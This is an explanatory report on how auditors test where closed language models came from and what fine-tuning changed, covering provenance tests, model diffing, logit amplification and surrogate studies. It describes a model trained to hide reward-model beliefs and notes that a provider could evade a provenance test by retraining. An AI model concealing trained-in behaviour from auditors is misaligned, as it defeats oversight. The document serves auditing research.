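In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was built on another by comparing their answers. Fine-tuning changes a model only a little, so a derived model should still choose many of the same words as its base.

The auditor draws a random set of short prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost every model continues with "be". The auditor sends each prompt to the suspect and to the candidate base, and compares only the first token of the two answers. With T prompts, the agreement rate is

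μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same first token) / T

If the API picks its tokens at random, the auditor can repeat a prompt and take the most frequent answer.

No value of μ proves descent by itself, because unrelated models also often agree. The auditor therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should do the same kind of work as the candidate base but cannot be the suspect's ancestors. The suspect has to agree with the candidate base more often than with any of the controls, by more than chance would explain.

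In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect's output matches the candidate base's on 46% of them and three controls' on 42%, 40% and 35%. The auditor compares the base's match rate with each control's using a z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. The null hypothesis in each test is that the base is no closer to the suspect than the control is. The p-values are about 0.036 and 0.003 for the first two controls and less than 0.000001 for the third.

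Running three tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the auditor reports a match. If the closest control had agreed on 43% of the prompts instead of 42%, its p-value would have been about 0.09 and the auditor would not have reported a match.

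Often an auditor suspects that a closed model has an open base but doesn't know which one. The auditor then measures the suspect's agreement with every candidate and every control, and finds the closest model. The auditor reports a match only if that model is a candidate and agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other candidate and control does, after correction for all of those comparisons.

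Nikolić and colleagues tested whether an auditor could identify a derived model's base without naming one suspect in advance. They used two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models of one to four billion parameters and the other with 383 of fewer than a billion. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct (precision), and the test found the true base of 80–90% of the derived models (recall). With 1,000 prompts, recall was 86% for the larger models and 68% for the smaller ones. When the auditor did name one suspected base in advance, precision was close to 100%.

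Precision fell slightly as the number of prompts rose. A larger sample lets the test detect fainter resemblances, some of which don't come from one model being built on the other. The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in which prompts were sampled. It doesn't cover independent models that resemble each other because their developers trained them on similar text.

Results also depend heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues picked only four controls at random, precision dropped to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Any two coding models look related when the controls are general-purpose models, so a test of Composer 2 would need other coding models as controls.

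The test is cheap on an ordinary API, since each query needs only one token in reply. Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of queries from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy by choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most, though they lost the formal statistical guarantee. Reasoning models can be much more expensive to test, because they produce a long hidden working text before the first word a customer sees. Nikolić and colleagues mention that a single query to OpenAI's o1 could cost more than a dollar.

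### Looking for inherited mistakes

A hosted chat service usually wraps a customer's prompt in a chat template, which marks who is speaking and may add instructions. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs of models. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received prompts without a template, but fell to 0.556 when each model received prompts in its recommended format. An auditor can give an open model prompts without a template, but usually can't remove the template from a closed one.

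Zhang and colleagues built their own test, Stemma, around multiple-choice questions because the template affects a model's choice of answer less than its choice of first word. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variants to work out how copies are related.

The auditor tests the open model on 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and selects from the questions it gets wrong. For each selected question, the open model must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and prefer it by a clear margin, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. Correct answers don't help, because good models share them whatever their origin. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The auditor asks the closed model each of these questions with the options in four different orders and, using only its text output, counts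 how many of the 160 answers repeat the open model's mistakes.

Stemma's AUC on the 770 pairs was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran four earlier methods, which detected between 7% and 19%, but as Stemma's inventors they are not the ideal people to test competing methods. In another trial, they varied the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the use of retrieved documents, and Stemma detected 93.5% at the same false alarm rate.

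At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who compares a closed model with 100 unrelated open ones should expect about one false match. A provider that knows how Stemma works could also evade it easily by training its model to answer the questions differently, since they come from a public set. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against such a provider, and they advise against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation.

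*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a different kind of test for developers who know the order in which their model saw its training texts. A model tends to memorize later texts better than earlier ones. If a suspect model also assigns higher probabilities to the later texts, it was probably built on the developer's model, since the order could not have affected an independently trained model. The test needs no control models. It gave low p-values even when the suspect's API returned only text and the developer had to estimate the probabilities from single queries. When the developer had only text the suspect had already generated, the test needed several hundred thousand tokens, far too many to trace a social media post.

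An auditor cannot assume that the published error rates hold for a model like Composer 2. The largest models in the two benchmarks have 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has just over a trillion. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor also used about three times as much compute for further training as went into training the base model. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning on large and varied data can erase so much of a model's resemblance to its base that their test misses the connection.

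### Comparing the weights themselves

Anyone who can read both sets of weights has much better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if their design and data are the same. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

In April 2026 the networking company Cisco released a free program for this comparison, the Model Provenance Kit. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes two stages. The kit first compares the models' configuration files, which list such things as the number and type of layers. If these are inconclusive, it loads the weights and computes five signals, which SC Media names:

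| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the vectors that stand for different tokens lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The learned settings of the layers that keep activations at a steady scale |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer |
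| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, number by number |

The token vectors are especially informative. Their arrangement is particular to one training run and survives fine-tuning.

According to Help Net Security, the kit's first stage classifies two models with identical architecture as related without looking at their weights. But Cisco itself points out that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights. A developer can train a published design from scratch, so an auditor who wants to make a claim about weights should always run the second stage.

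Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the kit achieved 96.4% accuracy on a test of 111 pairs, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.963. The kit missed four related pairs, all of which involved extreme distillation or major structural changes. These figures imply that the test had 56 related pairs, of which the kit found 52, and 55 unrelated pairs, none of which it wrongly flagged as related. With so few unrelated pairs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 5%. SC Media reports that the kit was right every time on ordinary derivatives, such as two fine-tuned versions of one base.

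Cisco also defined what counts as a relationship between models in its Model Provenance Constitution. According to TechRepublic's *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security*, the definition includes direct and indirect descent, mechanical transformations, and chains of several such steps. It excludes independent models that merely resemble each other. Such definitions are useful because brand names can hide what a model was built on. In another paper, Cisco notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models contain weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others start from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own models.

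For a closed model, only the provider or a contracted auditor it admits can make this comparison. The remote access that Casper and colleagues propose would be enough, since the auditor needs only the scores. The auditor would still need to know that the file on the provider's server was the model customers use. A commitment to the weights, like the one FlashProve relies on, could establish that.

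### The mystery of Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026, about a week before Composer 2 came out, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. Many people took it for an early version of DeepSeek V4, which Chinese media expected in April. Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, both of which matched the rumours about V4. When Reuters questioned the chatbot, it gave its training cutoff as May 2025, as did DeepSeek's own chatbot.

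The AI engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought Hunter Alpha's style of reasoning was "probably the strongest signal" of a link to DeepSeek, because such a style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed. In NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing*, he says Hunter Alpha differed from DeepSeek's existing models in how it handled tokens and in its apparent architecture.

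Ozkul was right. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi's* reports that on 18 March Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, identified the model as a test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Luo Fuli, who led the Xiaomi team, had worked on DeepSeek's R1 model. She may have brought some training methods with her, which would explain a similar style without any shared weights, but nobody has shown this. In August, the newsletter item on Ox Alpha still mistakenly described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4.

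The clues were accurate, but several developers could have built a model of that size with that cutoff date. Nobody outside DeepSeek could run a proper provenance test against V4, because DeepSeek had not released it. Testers could only compare Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's older models, and Ozkul found the differences in that comparison.

Asking the model did not help, because the chatbot would not name its developer and said only that it was a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, which was true of both Xiaomi and DeepSeek models. Even a direct answer would have been poor evidence, since a provider can write any name into the hidden instructions. A model may also give the wrong name without anyone intending it, if its training data contains conversations in which another company's chatbot introduces itself.

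### Descent and distillation

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities and habits without receiving any of its weights, whereas a derived model starts from the weights of its base.

A model can be built from one model's weights and trained on another's output. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the output of its own R1 model. The weights come from Llama, and the way of reasoning comes from R1. Whether it counts as a DeepSeek model depends on what the auditor wants to know.

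Someone looking for inherited weaknesses needs to know whether the closed model started from the open model's weights. An attack computed on Llama's internals has a reasonable chance of working on a model that started from Llama's weights, but there is less reason to expect this if the two models share only some training text. But a developer who wants to know whether a rival trained on its model's answers would learn little from comparing weights, because the two models may have completely different architectures.

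Tests that use only a model's answers do not cleanly separate models built on an open model from models distilled from it. Nikolić and colleagues expect false matches between independent models with similar training data, and a distilled model is trained on output that closely resembles its teacher. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related in their benchmark. A high score on either test could in principle come from distillation alone. Fine-tuning experiments may help tell the cases apart, because some hidden traits seem to pass from teacher to student only if both started from the same base, an effect known as subliminal learning.

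A teacher model's provider can also mark its output so that distillation can be detected later. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) change how the teacher samples tokens, so that any student trained on its output acquires a detectable bias. They use a stand-in for the unknown student to work out which tokens would leave the strongest trace after training. On mathematics, dialogue and coding tasks, their method detected distillation more reliably than earlier methods for the same loss of quality, even when they did not know the student's architecture. The provider has to mark the output before the student's developer collects it, so an outside auditor cannot apply the method to a model that already exists.

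### What an auditor may say afterwards

How much a result should change an auditor's mind depends on what the auditor believed before. Suppose that Stemma's error rates held for large closed models, which nobody has shown, and that other evidence made it 50% likely that a closed model came from a certain base. A match would raise that probability to about 99%, and a failure to match would lower it to 11%. If the auditor had no lead and tried 100 equally likely candidates, a match with one of them would raise its probability from 1% to only 47%. The auditor would then need to follow up with fresh questions or a different method before naming anyone.

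After a match on a black-box test, an auditor can say that the closed model resembles the open base model more closely than it resembles any of the controls, and that the match is unlikely to be due to chance. The report should name the controls and give the false-alarm rate, since the strength of the evidence depends on both. To say that the provider built its model on the base, the auditor also has to rule out distillation and shared training data as explanations. A match on the weights or an admission from the provider would do this. A leaked identifier together with a black-box match would persuade most people.

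A closed model may not have its base's faults, even if it was certainly built on that base. Robinson said Composer 2 scored so differently from Kimi K2.5 because of Cursor's extra training. An auditor who knows the base knows which faults to look for first, but still has to test for them in the closed model.

If no candidate matches, the auditor can say only that this test, with this many prompts, found no sign of these bases. According to Nikolić and colleagues, a negative result may mean that there is no relationship or that the sample was too small to detect one. Their test missed 10% to 20% of derived models under good conditions, and it is more likely to miss a model if the provider trained it heavily or set out to deceive. The true base may also not have been among the candidates. A negative result therefore never justifies claiming that a company trained its model from scratch, a claim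 that would have been false for Composer 2.

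## What can outputs alone reveal about how two models differ?

An auditor who knows that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 still has to find out what the extra training changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that ordinary tests are of limited help, because people write them to catch risks they already have in mind. Programmers reviewing a long program have a similar problem, and they solve it by reading only the lines that changed since the last version, known as the diff. In model diffing, the auditor likewise searches for systematic differences between two language models, without deciding in advance what to look for.

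### Turning 1,000 pairs of answers into hypotheses

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between models from their text alone. Both methods start by sending the two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Any two answers to a prompt differ somehow, so the difficulty is finding the differences that recur across the 1,000 pairs of answers.

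One method leaves most of the reading to a language model:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair and lists the differences it finds, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that remarks about the same trait look alike whichever model they describe. An embedding model turns each remark into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a clustering program groups the remarks that lie close together.
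3. Gemini sums up each group in one sentence, the hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the trait to the model that most of the remarks describe. It discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

The rival method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records what happens inside the reader. An auditor can use this method on closed models because it requires only their text output, and the reader is open.

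The reader's activations are hard to interpret directly, since each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them in a more readable form. In its basic version, it turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁·h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂·f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

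‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, so nearly all of them are zero for any given token, hence "sparse". Because so few features are active at a time, each one tends to stand for something that recurs in text, and a person can often recognise it, for instance as table syntax or financial advice. The idea goes back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters. They also list its known problems, including that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

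For each feature, the auditor counts how many of each model's answers activate it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labels the features with the largest gaps between the two models and turns them into hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues also showed the reader the prompts, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?".

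### Frequency and accuracy

A pattern in 1,000 prompts may be a coincidence, so Kempf and colleagues checked every hypothesis on 500 prompts that neither method had seen. A language model acted as judge. It received the hypothesis and the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about, and chose the answer that showed the trait more strongly, or neither. The verdict J is 1 if the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis, −1 if it picks the other and 0 if it picks neither. For n prompts,

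frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Earlier work had merged frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A trait that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does a trait that applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would want to follow up the rare trait and could probably ignore the other, which is barely more accurate than chance.

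Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models. The first pair was Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, training that can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a copy fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The third, which is closed, was the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of its successor. The table gives some of the hypotheses in shortened form.

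| Pair | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | The fine-tuned copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | The fine-tuned copy gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen | The fine-tuned copy gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified | Reader | 96.5% | 17.2% |
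| Gemma | The fine-tuned copy confidently makes things up | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini | The preview organises information in tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | The preview uses more of the characters that draw tables | Reader | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The methods were about equally accurate. The language model described behaviour in general terms, while the reader often picked out particular words and symbols. Both found the harmful advice in Qwen, but only the language model detected that the fine-tuned copy's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496.

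The methods found changes in Gemini that Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed them with a plain text search, which needs no judge. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. This is good evidence that an outsider can find real changes in a closed model, but these were changes of format and style. The hypotheses about Gemini were also less accurate on average (63% for the language model and 72% for the reader) than those about the other pairs, for which both methods averaged more than 87%. Two releases of a commercial model probably differ less than a model and a copy that researchers have deliberately spoiled.

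### How many prompts a rare behaviour needs

The harmful advice appeared on 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). All 17 cases pointed to the fine-tuned model, but with so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

If a behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that an auditor sees no case in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.034 and n = 100, this is about 3%, so a hundred ordinary prompts would almost certainly have elicited the harmful advice at least once.

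A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 prompts is a different matter. An auditor with 500 prompts has a 95% chance of missing it completely. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 prompts

A method that looks for clusters of similar remarks would need more than one case. For a 95% chance of at least five cases, the number of prompts rises to about 92,000. But a service that answers ten million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 1,000 times a day. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) makes the general point that users regularly meet behaviours no tester has seen, because they use a model so much more than testers can.

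By the same formula, an auditor who finds no cases in 500 prompts cannot rule out a true rate as high as 0.6%, or one in 167.

These figures apply only if the auditor's prompts resemble the ones the model will get in use, because how often a fault appears depends on the prompts as well as the model. The fine-tuned Qwen would presumably give bad advice far more often if every prompt were about money, so an auditor who suspects a particular fault can save a lot of work by writing prompts likely to trigger it.

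### The difference that both methods missed

Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender, which was the only change Gemma's trainers intended. Both instead found side effects such as shorter answers and repetition.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the fine-tuned model assumed the user was a woman when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?". But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out such an assumption. Even on those, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. A larger trial with 513 suitable prompts found no significant difference either. The judge was also inconsistent. It classified the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one travel guide to Morocco, and as general cultural advice in a nearly identical one.

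Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that compares two models without relying on a fixed set of prompts. The agent, a language model that can act in several steps, writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, studies the answers and decides what to try next. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The researchers told it to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and it seldom reported a difference when they gave it two identical models.

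The agent found conditional behaviour that a fixed set of prompts could easily miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. In another test, the researchers secretly told one model never to use the letter "e" when a prompt contained quotation marks, and the agent worked out both the rule and its trigger. But the agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than at identifying when the change applied.

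Google DeepMind also tested whether access to the original model helped. The researchers planted subtle changes in a model, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, then gave the same task to an agent that could query both models and one that could query only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always did better. Two-space indentation is normal, so nobody would think it odd without seeing that the original model used four.

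Yet the agent also failed to find the gender assumption in Gemma, even though it could have asked about wedding clothes. The other differences were real and easier to find. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model. That seems a fair criticism of the test, but auditors will face the same problem, because a commercial model's new version will also have many harmless differences that make a harmful one harder to find.

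### Measuring a model's distance from its peers

An auditor often has a suspicion about a model but no earlier version or base model to compare it with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, study what they call proprietary alignment, in which a provider shapes a model's answers to suit its own rules or interests. There is no agreed standard for how a chatbot should discuss Taiwan or the company that made it, so they measure how much the target model's answers differ from those of several baseline models.

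The auditor puts the same questions to every model and uses an embedding model to place all the answers in a shared semantic space, in which texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If e(M, q) is the position of model M's answer to question q, the cosine distance between two models' answers is

1 − cos(e(M, q), e(M′, q))

The distance is zero when both answers point the same way. Averaging it over all the other models and then over all N questions gives the model's deviation score D(M).

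Any model will lie some distance from the rest, so the auditor compares the target's average distance, x̄_T, with that of the baselines, x̄_B, using Welch's t-test:

t = (x̄_T − x̄_B) / √(s_T²/N + s_B²/N)

Here s_T² and s_B² are the variances of the distances across questions. The null hypothesis is that the target is no farther out than the baselines.

Embedding distance does not show in what way answers differ, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum added a language-model judge that scores every answer on a scale from factual objectivity to open censorship or favouritism towards the provider. For each question, the auditor subtracts the other models' median score from the target's score, then takes the median of these differences over all questions. To find a p-value, the auditor resamples the questions 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates that median each time.

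They audited DeepSeek-R1, as served by DeepSeek, with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. They audited the Meta AI chatbot with 50 questions about Meta. The last column gives the gap between the target and the baselines on a ten-point scale, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Questions | Target | Target's distance | Baselines' distance | p-value (distance) | Gap on the judge's scale |
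|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 |

The baselines included a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's servers, which did not stand out on the Chinese questions. Llama 4 Maverick, an open relative of the model behind Meta AI, did not stand out on the questions about Meta either. These comparisons are more informative than how far a model's answers are from those of the other models, because they suggest that the unusual answers come from something the provider does on its own service, such as a filter, a hidden instruction or further training. The test cannot distinguish between these causes.

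### Is an unusual answer a bad one?

A model can differ from the majority because it is the only one that is right. If seven models repeat a common mistake and the eighth corrects it, the eighth has the highest difference score. If all eight share a fault, none of them stands out.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that their framework does not judge whether a provider's choices are legitimate. They acknowledge that most of their baselines come from Western companies and that other baselines could give different results. For example, if the baselines were seven Chinese models, an American model might be the outlier on Taiwan.

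They do have a good answer to the narrower objection that the target may simply write differently from the others. A difference in style should show up on every subject, but DeepSeek-R1 deviated only on the Chinese questions, not on the American ones. This links the deviation to China but doesn't show that the answers are worse. The judge goes further by checking for evasion and refusals, but its scale includes a standard for good answers, which the framework was supposed to do without.

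Very small p-values can also be misleading. When the researchers treated each of the eight models in turn as the target, the distance test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the American questions with a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. But its distance was 0.0327, only slightly above the average of 0.0268, and the judge found nothing unusual. With enough questions, even a habit of style becomes statistically significant. An auditor should therefore look at the size of the gap as well as the p-value, then read the answers and check them against the facts. The audit report can then name the questions on which a provider's service is evasive or wrong, which is a stronger claim than saying the service is different.

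### Finding traces in the logits

A model scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, but its text output contains only the tokens selected. Fine-tuning can shift these scores slightly without changing which token is selected.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these shifts to work out what a model has learned. They feed the same ordinary web text to the fine-tuned model and its base. At every position x in the text, they compute the difference between the two logits for each token v in the vocabulary:

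Δᵥ(x) = zᵥ(x, fine-tuned) − zᵥ(x, base)

One method is to list, at each position in a text, the 100 tokens whose scores increase the most from one model to the other, then count how often each token is listed across the whole text. The default text is the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents, or 30,000 positions. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a text about something else, and counting over thousands of positions can reveal that small difference.

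Kocher and colleagues ran their most demanding test on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Those researchers had then trained the model to hide what it had learned. Diff Mining's list of tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and Kocher's team matched the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Spanish text produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about Spanish answers.

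They made these matches with the list of beliefs in front of them. An auditor without the list would know from "chocolate" which subject to ask about but not what to expect, and would learn little from "math" or "Tech", which also counted as matches. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit, and it looks well suited to that because it gives auditors subjects to ask about even when they have no prior suspicion.

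If training covered several subjects, their tokens end up in one list. A variant of Diff Mining separates them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits the table of logit differences into a few groups of tokens whose values tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, this method produced one group of mostly baking words and another of mostly programming words.

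### Making a rare behaviour common

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes up the problem of behaviour too rare for standard tests to catch. The method, logit difference amplification, exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. At each step of an answer, a program combines the two models' log-probabilities for every possible next token u and draws the token from the result:

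log p_amplified(u) = (1 + β)·log p_fine-tuned(u) − β·log p_base(u) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0, the program runs the fine-tuned model unchanged. As β grows, tokens that fine-tuning made more likely become even more likely.

Suppose a harmful answer begins with a particular token, and the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of one in 10,000 while the base model gives it one in 100,000. Fine-tuning has made the token ten times as likely, so each unit of β multiplies its odds by roughly ten. With β = 2, its probability is about 1%, and an auditor needs about 300 prompts instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If both models had given the token a probability of one in 10,000, amplification would not have helped. The method therefore finds faults that fine-tuning added or made worse, but misses those that were equally likely in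 the base model.

Fine-tuning may also have suppressed a fault without removing it. The auditor can then apply the formula in reverse, starting from the base model and moving away from the fine-tuned one, as in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). According to the same paper, amplified results from different models are hard to compare because the same setting shifts the probabilities by different amounts, depending on how much fine-tuning changed each model.

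Real behaviour unfolds over many tokens, and Kocher and colleagues point out that strong amplification makes the text incoherent. The auditor therefore has to amplify enough to reveal differences while keeping the text coherent. An amplified answer shows what to look for, but the auditor still has to estimate separately how often customers would get it.

An auditor without a base model can compare a model with itself. Skapars and Manino mix the model's ordinary next-token probabilities with those it gives when prompted to show the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Their method brought out the behaviour better than the standard approach in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Unlike diffing, it requires the auditor to name the behaviour beforehand.

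### Recovering what a model was taught

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amplification formula, with β = 1, can also be used to find which facts fine-tuning put into a model. Its method, contrastive decoding diffing, leaves out the chat template and starts from an empty text or a single word such as "The". With so little context, the base model does not strongly favor any continuation, so fine-tuning has the most influence on the output. To avoid nonsense, the method considers only tokens that the fine-tuned model rates at least a tenth as likely as its top token.

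The researchers tested this on four models, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of invented facts about subjects such as Roman concrete and a drug's approval. For each of the 20 resulting models, they generated 50 texts and had a language model summarise them. A grader then counted the exact names, numbers and procedures that the language model had recovered. Sixteen of the 20 averaged at least 4 out of 5, a score that requires at least two such details. An earlier method with full access to the models' internals averaged 2.42. Without amplification, the average for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, was only 1.82.

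The texts on all five subjects also mentioned a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one and a chemist in another. Nobody had meant to teach her name. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and kept reusing the name, so an auditor could have learned something about who wrote the data as well as what it contained.

These tests were easier than a real audit. Each model had just been trained intensively on one narrow subject, and Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such models are unrealistically easy to detect. Commercial fine-tuning covers thousands of subjects at once. Brzozowski and colleagues also got good results on models fine-tuned on four real datasets for causal reasoning, separately and combined, but those datasets are also narrow.

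### Which methods work on a closed model

Papers use "black-box" to mean different things. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the term for a method that amplifies logit differences, although a customer who receives only text cannot run it. The table sorts the methods by what the auditor needs from both models.

| Method | What it needs from both models | On today's closed APIs |
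|---|---|---|
| Diffing with a language model or a reader | Text | Works |
| Diffing agent | Text | Works |
| Distance from baseline models | Text | Works |
| Search for points of disagreement | Top log-probabilities | Works where the API reports them |
| Diff Mining | Full logits and the same tokenizer | Does not work |
| Logit difference amplification | Full next-token probabilities at every step and the same tokenizer | Does not work |
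| Contrastive decoding diffing | The same, and prompts without a chat template | Does not work |

The search for points of disagreement is a further experiment by Kempf and colleagues, and the only one of the probability methods that they or anyone else mentioned here ran on closed models. It uses the 20 likeliest tokens at each position of an answer and computes

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. The score is high where both models are confident but disagree. For the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, these disagreements were mostly about formatting, such as whether an equation begins with one dollar sign or two, and they revealed less than the text-only methods had.

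A short list of top log-probabilities cannot replace full logits in Diff Mining, because a token such as "chocolate" can become much more likely in a text about something else and still rank far below the top 20. Providers can run all of these methods on their own models, and so can a contracted auditor who gets the logits. But Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone with enough complete logits can work out the model's hidden dimension, so a provider has a reason to refuse them even to an auditor it trusts with large amounts of text.

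## Do findings about an open model's internals hold for a closed one?

Researchers who study an open model as a surrogate hope that their findings also hold for closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used eleven models to test whether such findings carry over. The first version, from June 2026, concluded that models often give the same answer for different reasons. The 24 November revision qualifies that conclusion and adds tests that are more useful to an auditor.

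### Measuring one direction of the hidden state

The main experiment used questions that a model answers with "true" or "false". A token's logit is the product of the hidden state h and that token's row of the matrix W. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

log p_true = w_true·h − C

log p_false = w_false·h − C

where C is the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A customer can't calculate C, because it depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. But C is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the log-odds ℓ:

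ℓ = log p_true − log p_false = (w_true − w_false)·h = v·h

The vector v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". An auditor can't see v or the hidden state h, but can use the log-odds to measure how far h extends along v. The log-odds don't measure any part of h at right angles to v.

To find out what an answer depends on, the auditor deletes one sentence of the prompt and asks again. The sentence's attribution is the resulting change in the log-odds:

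Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

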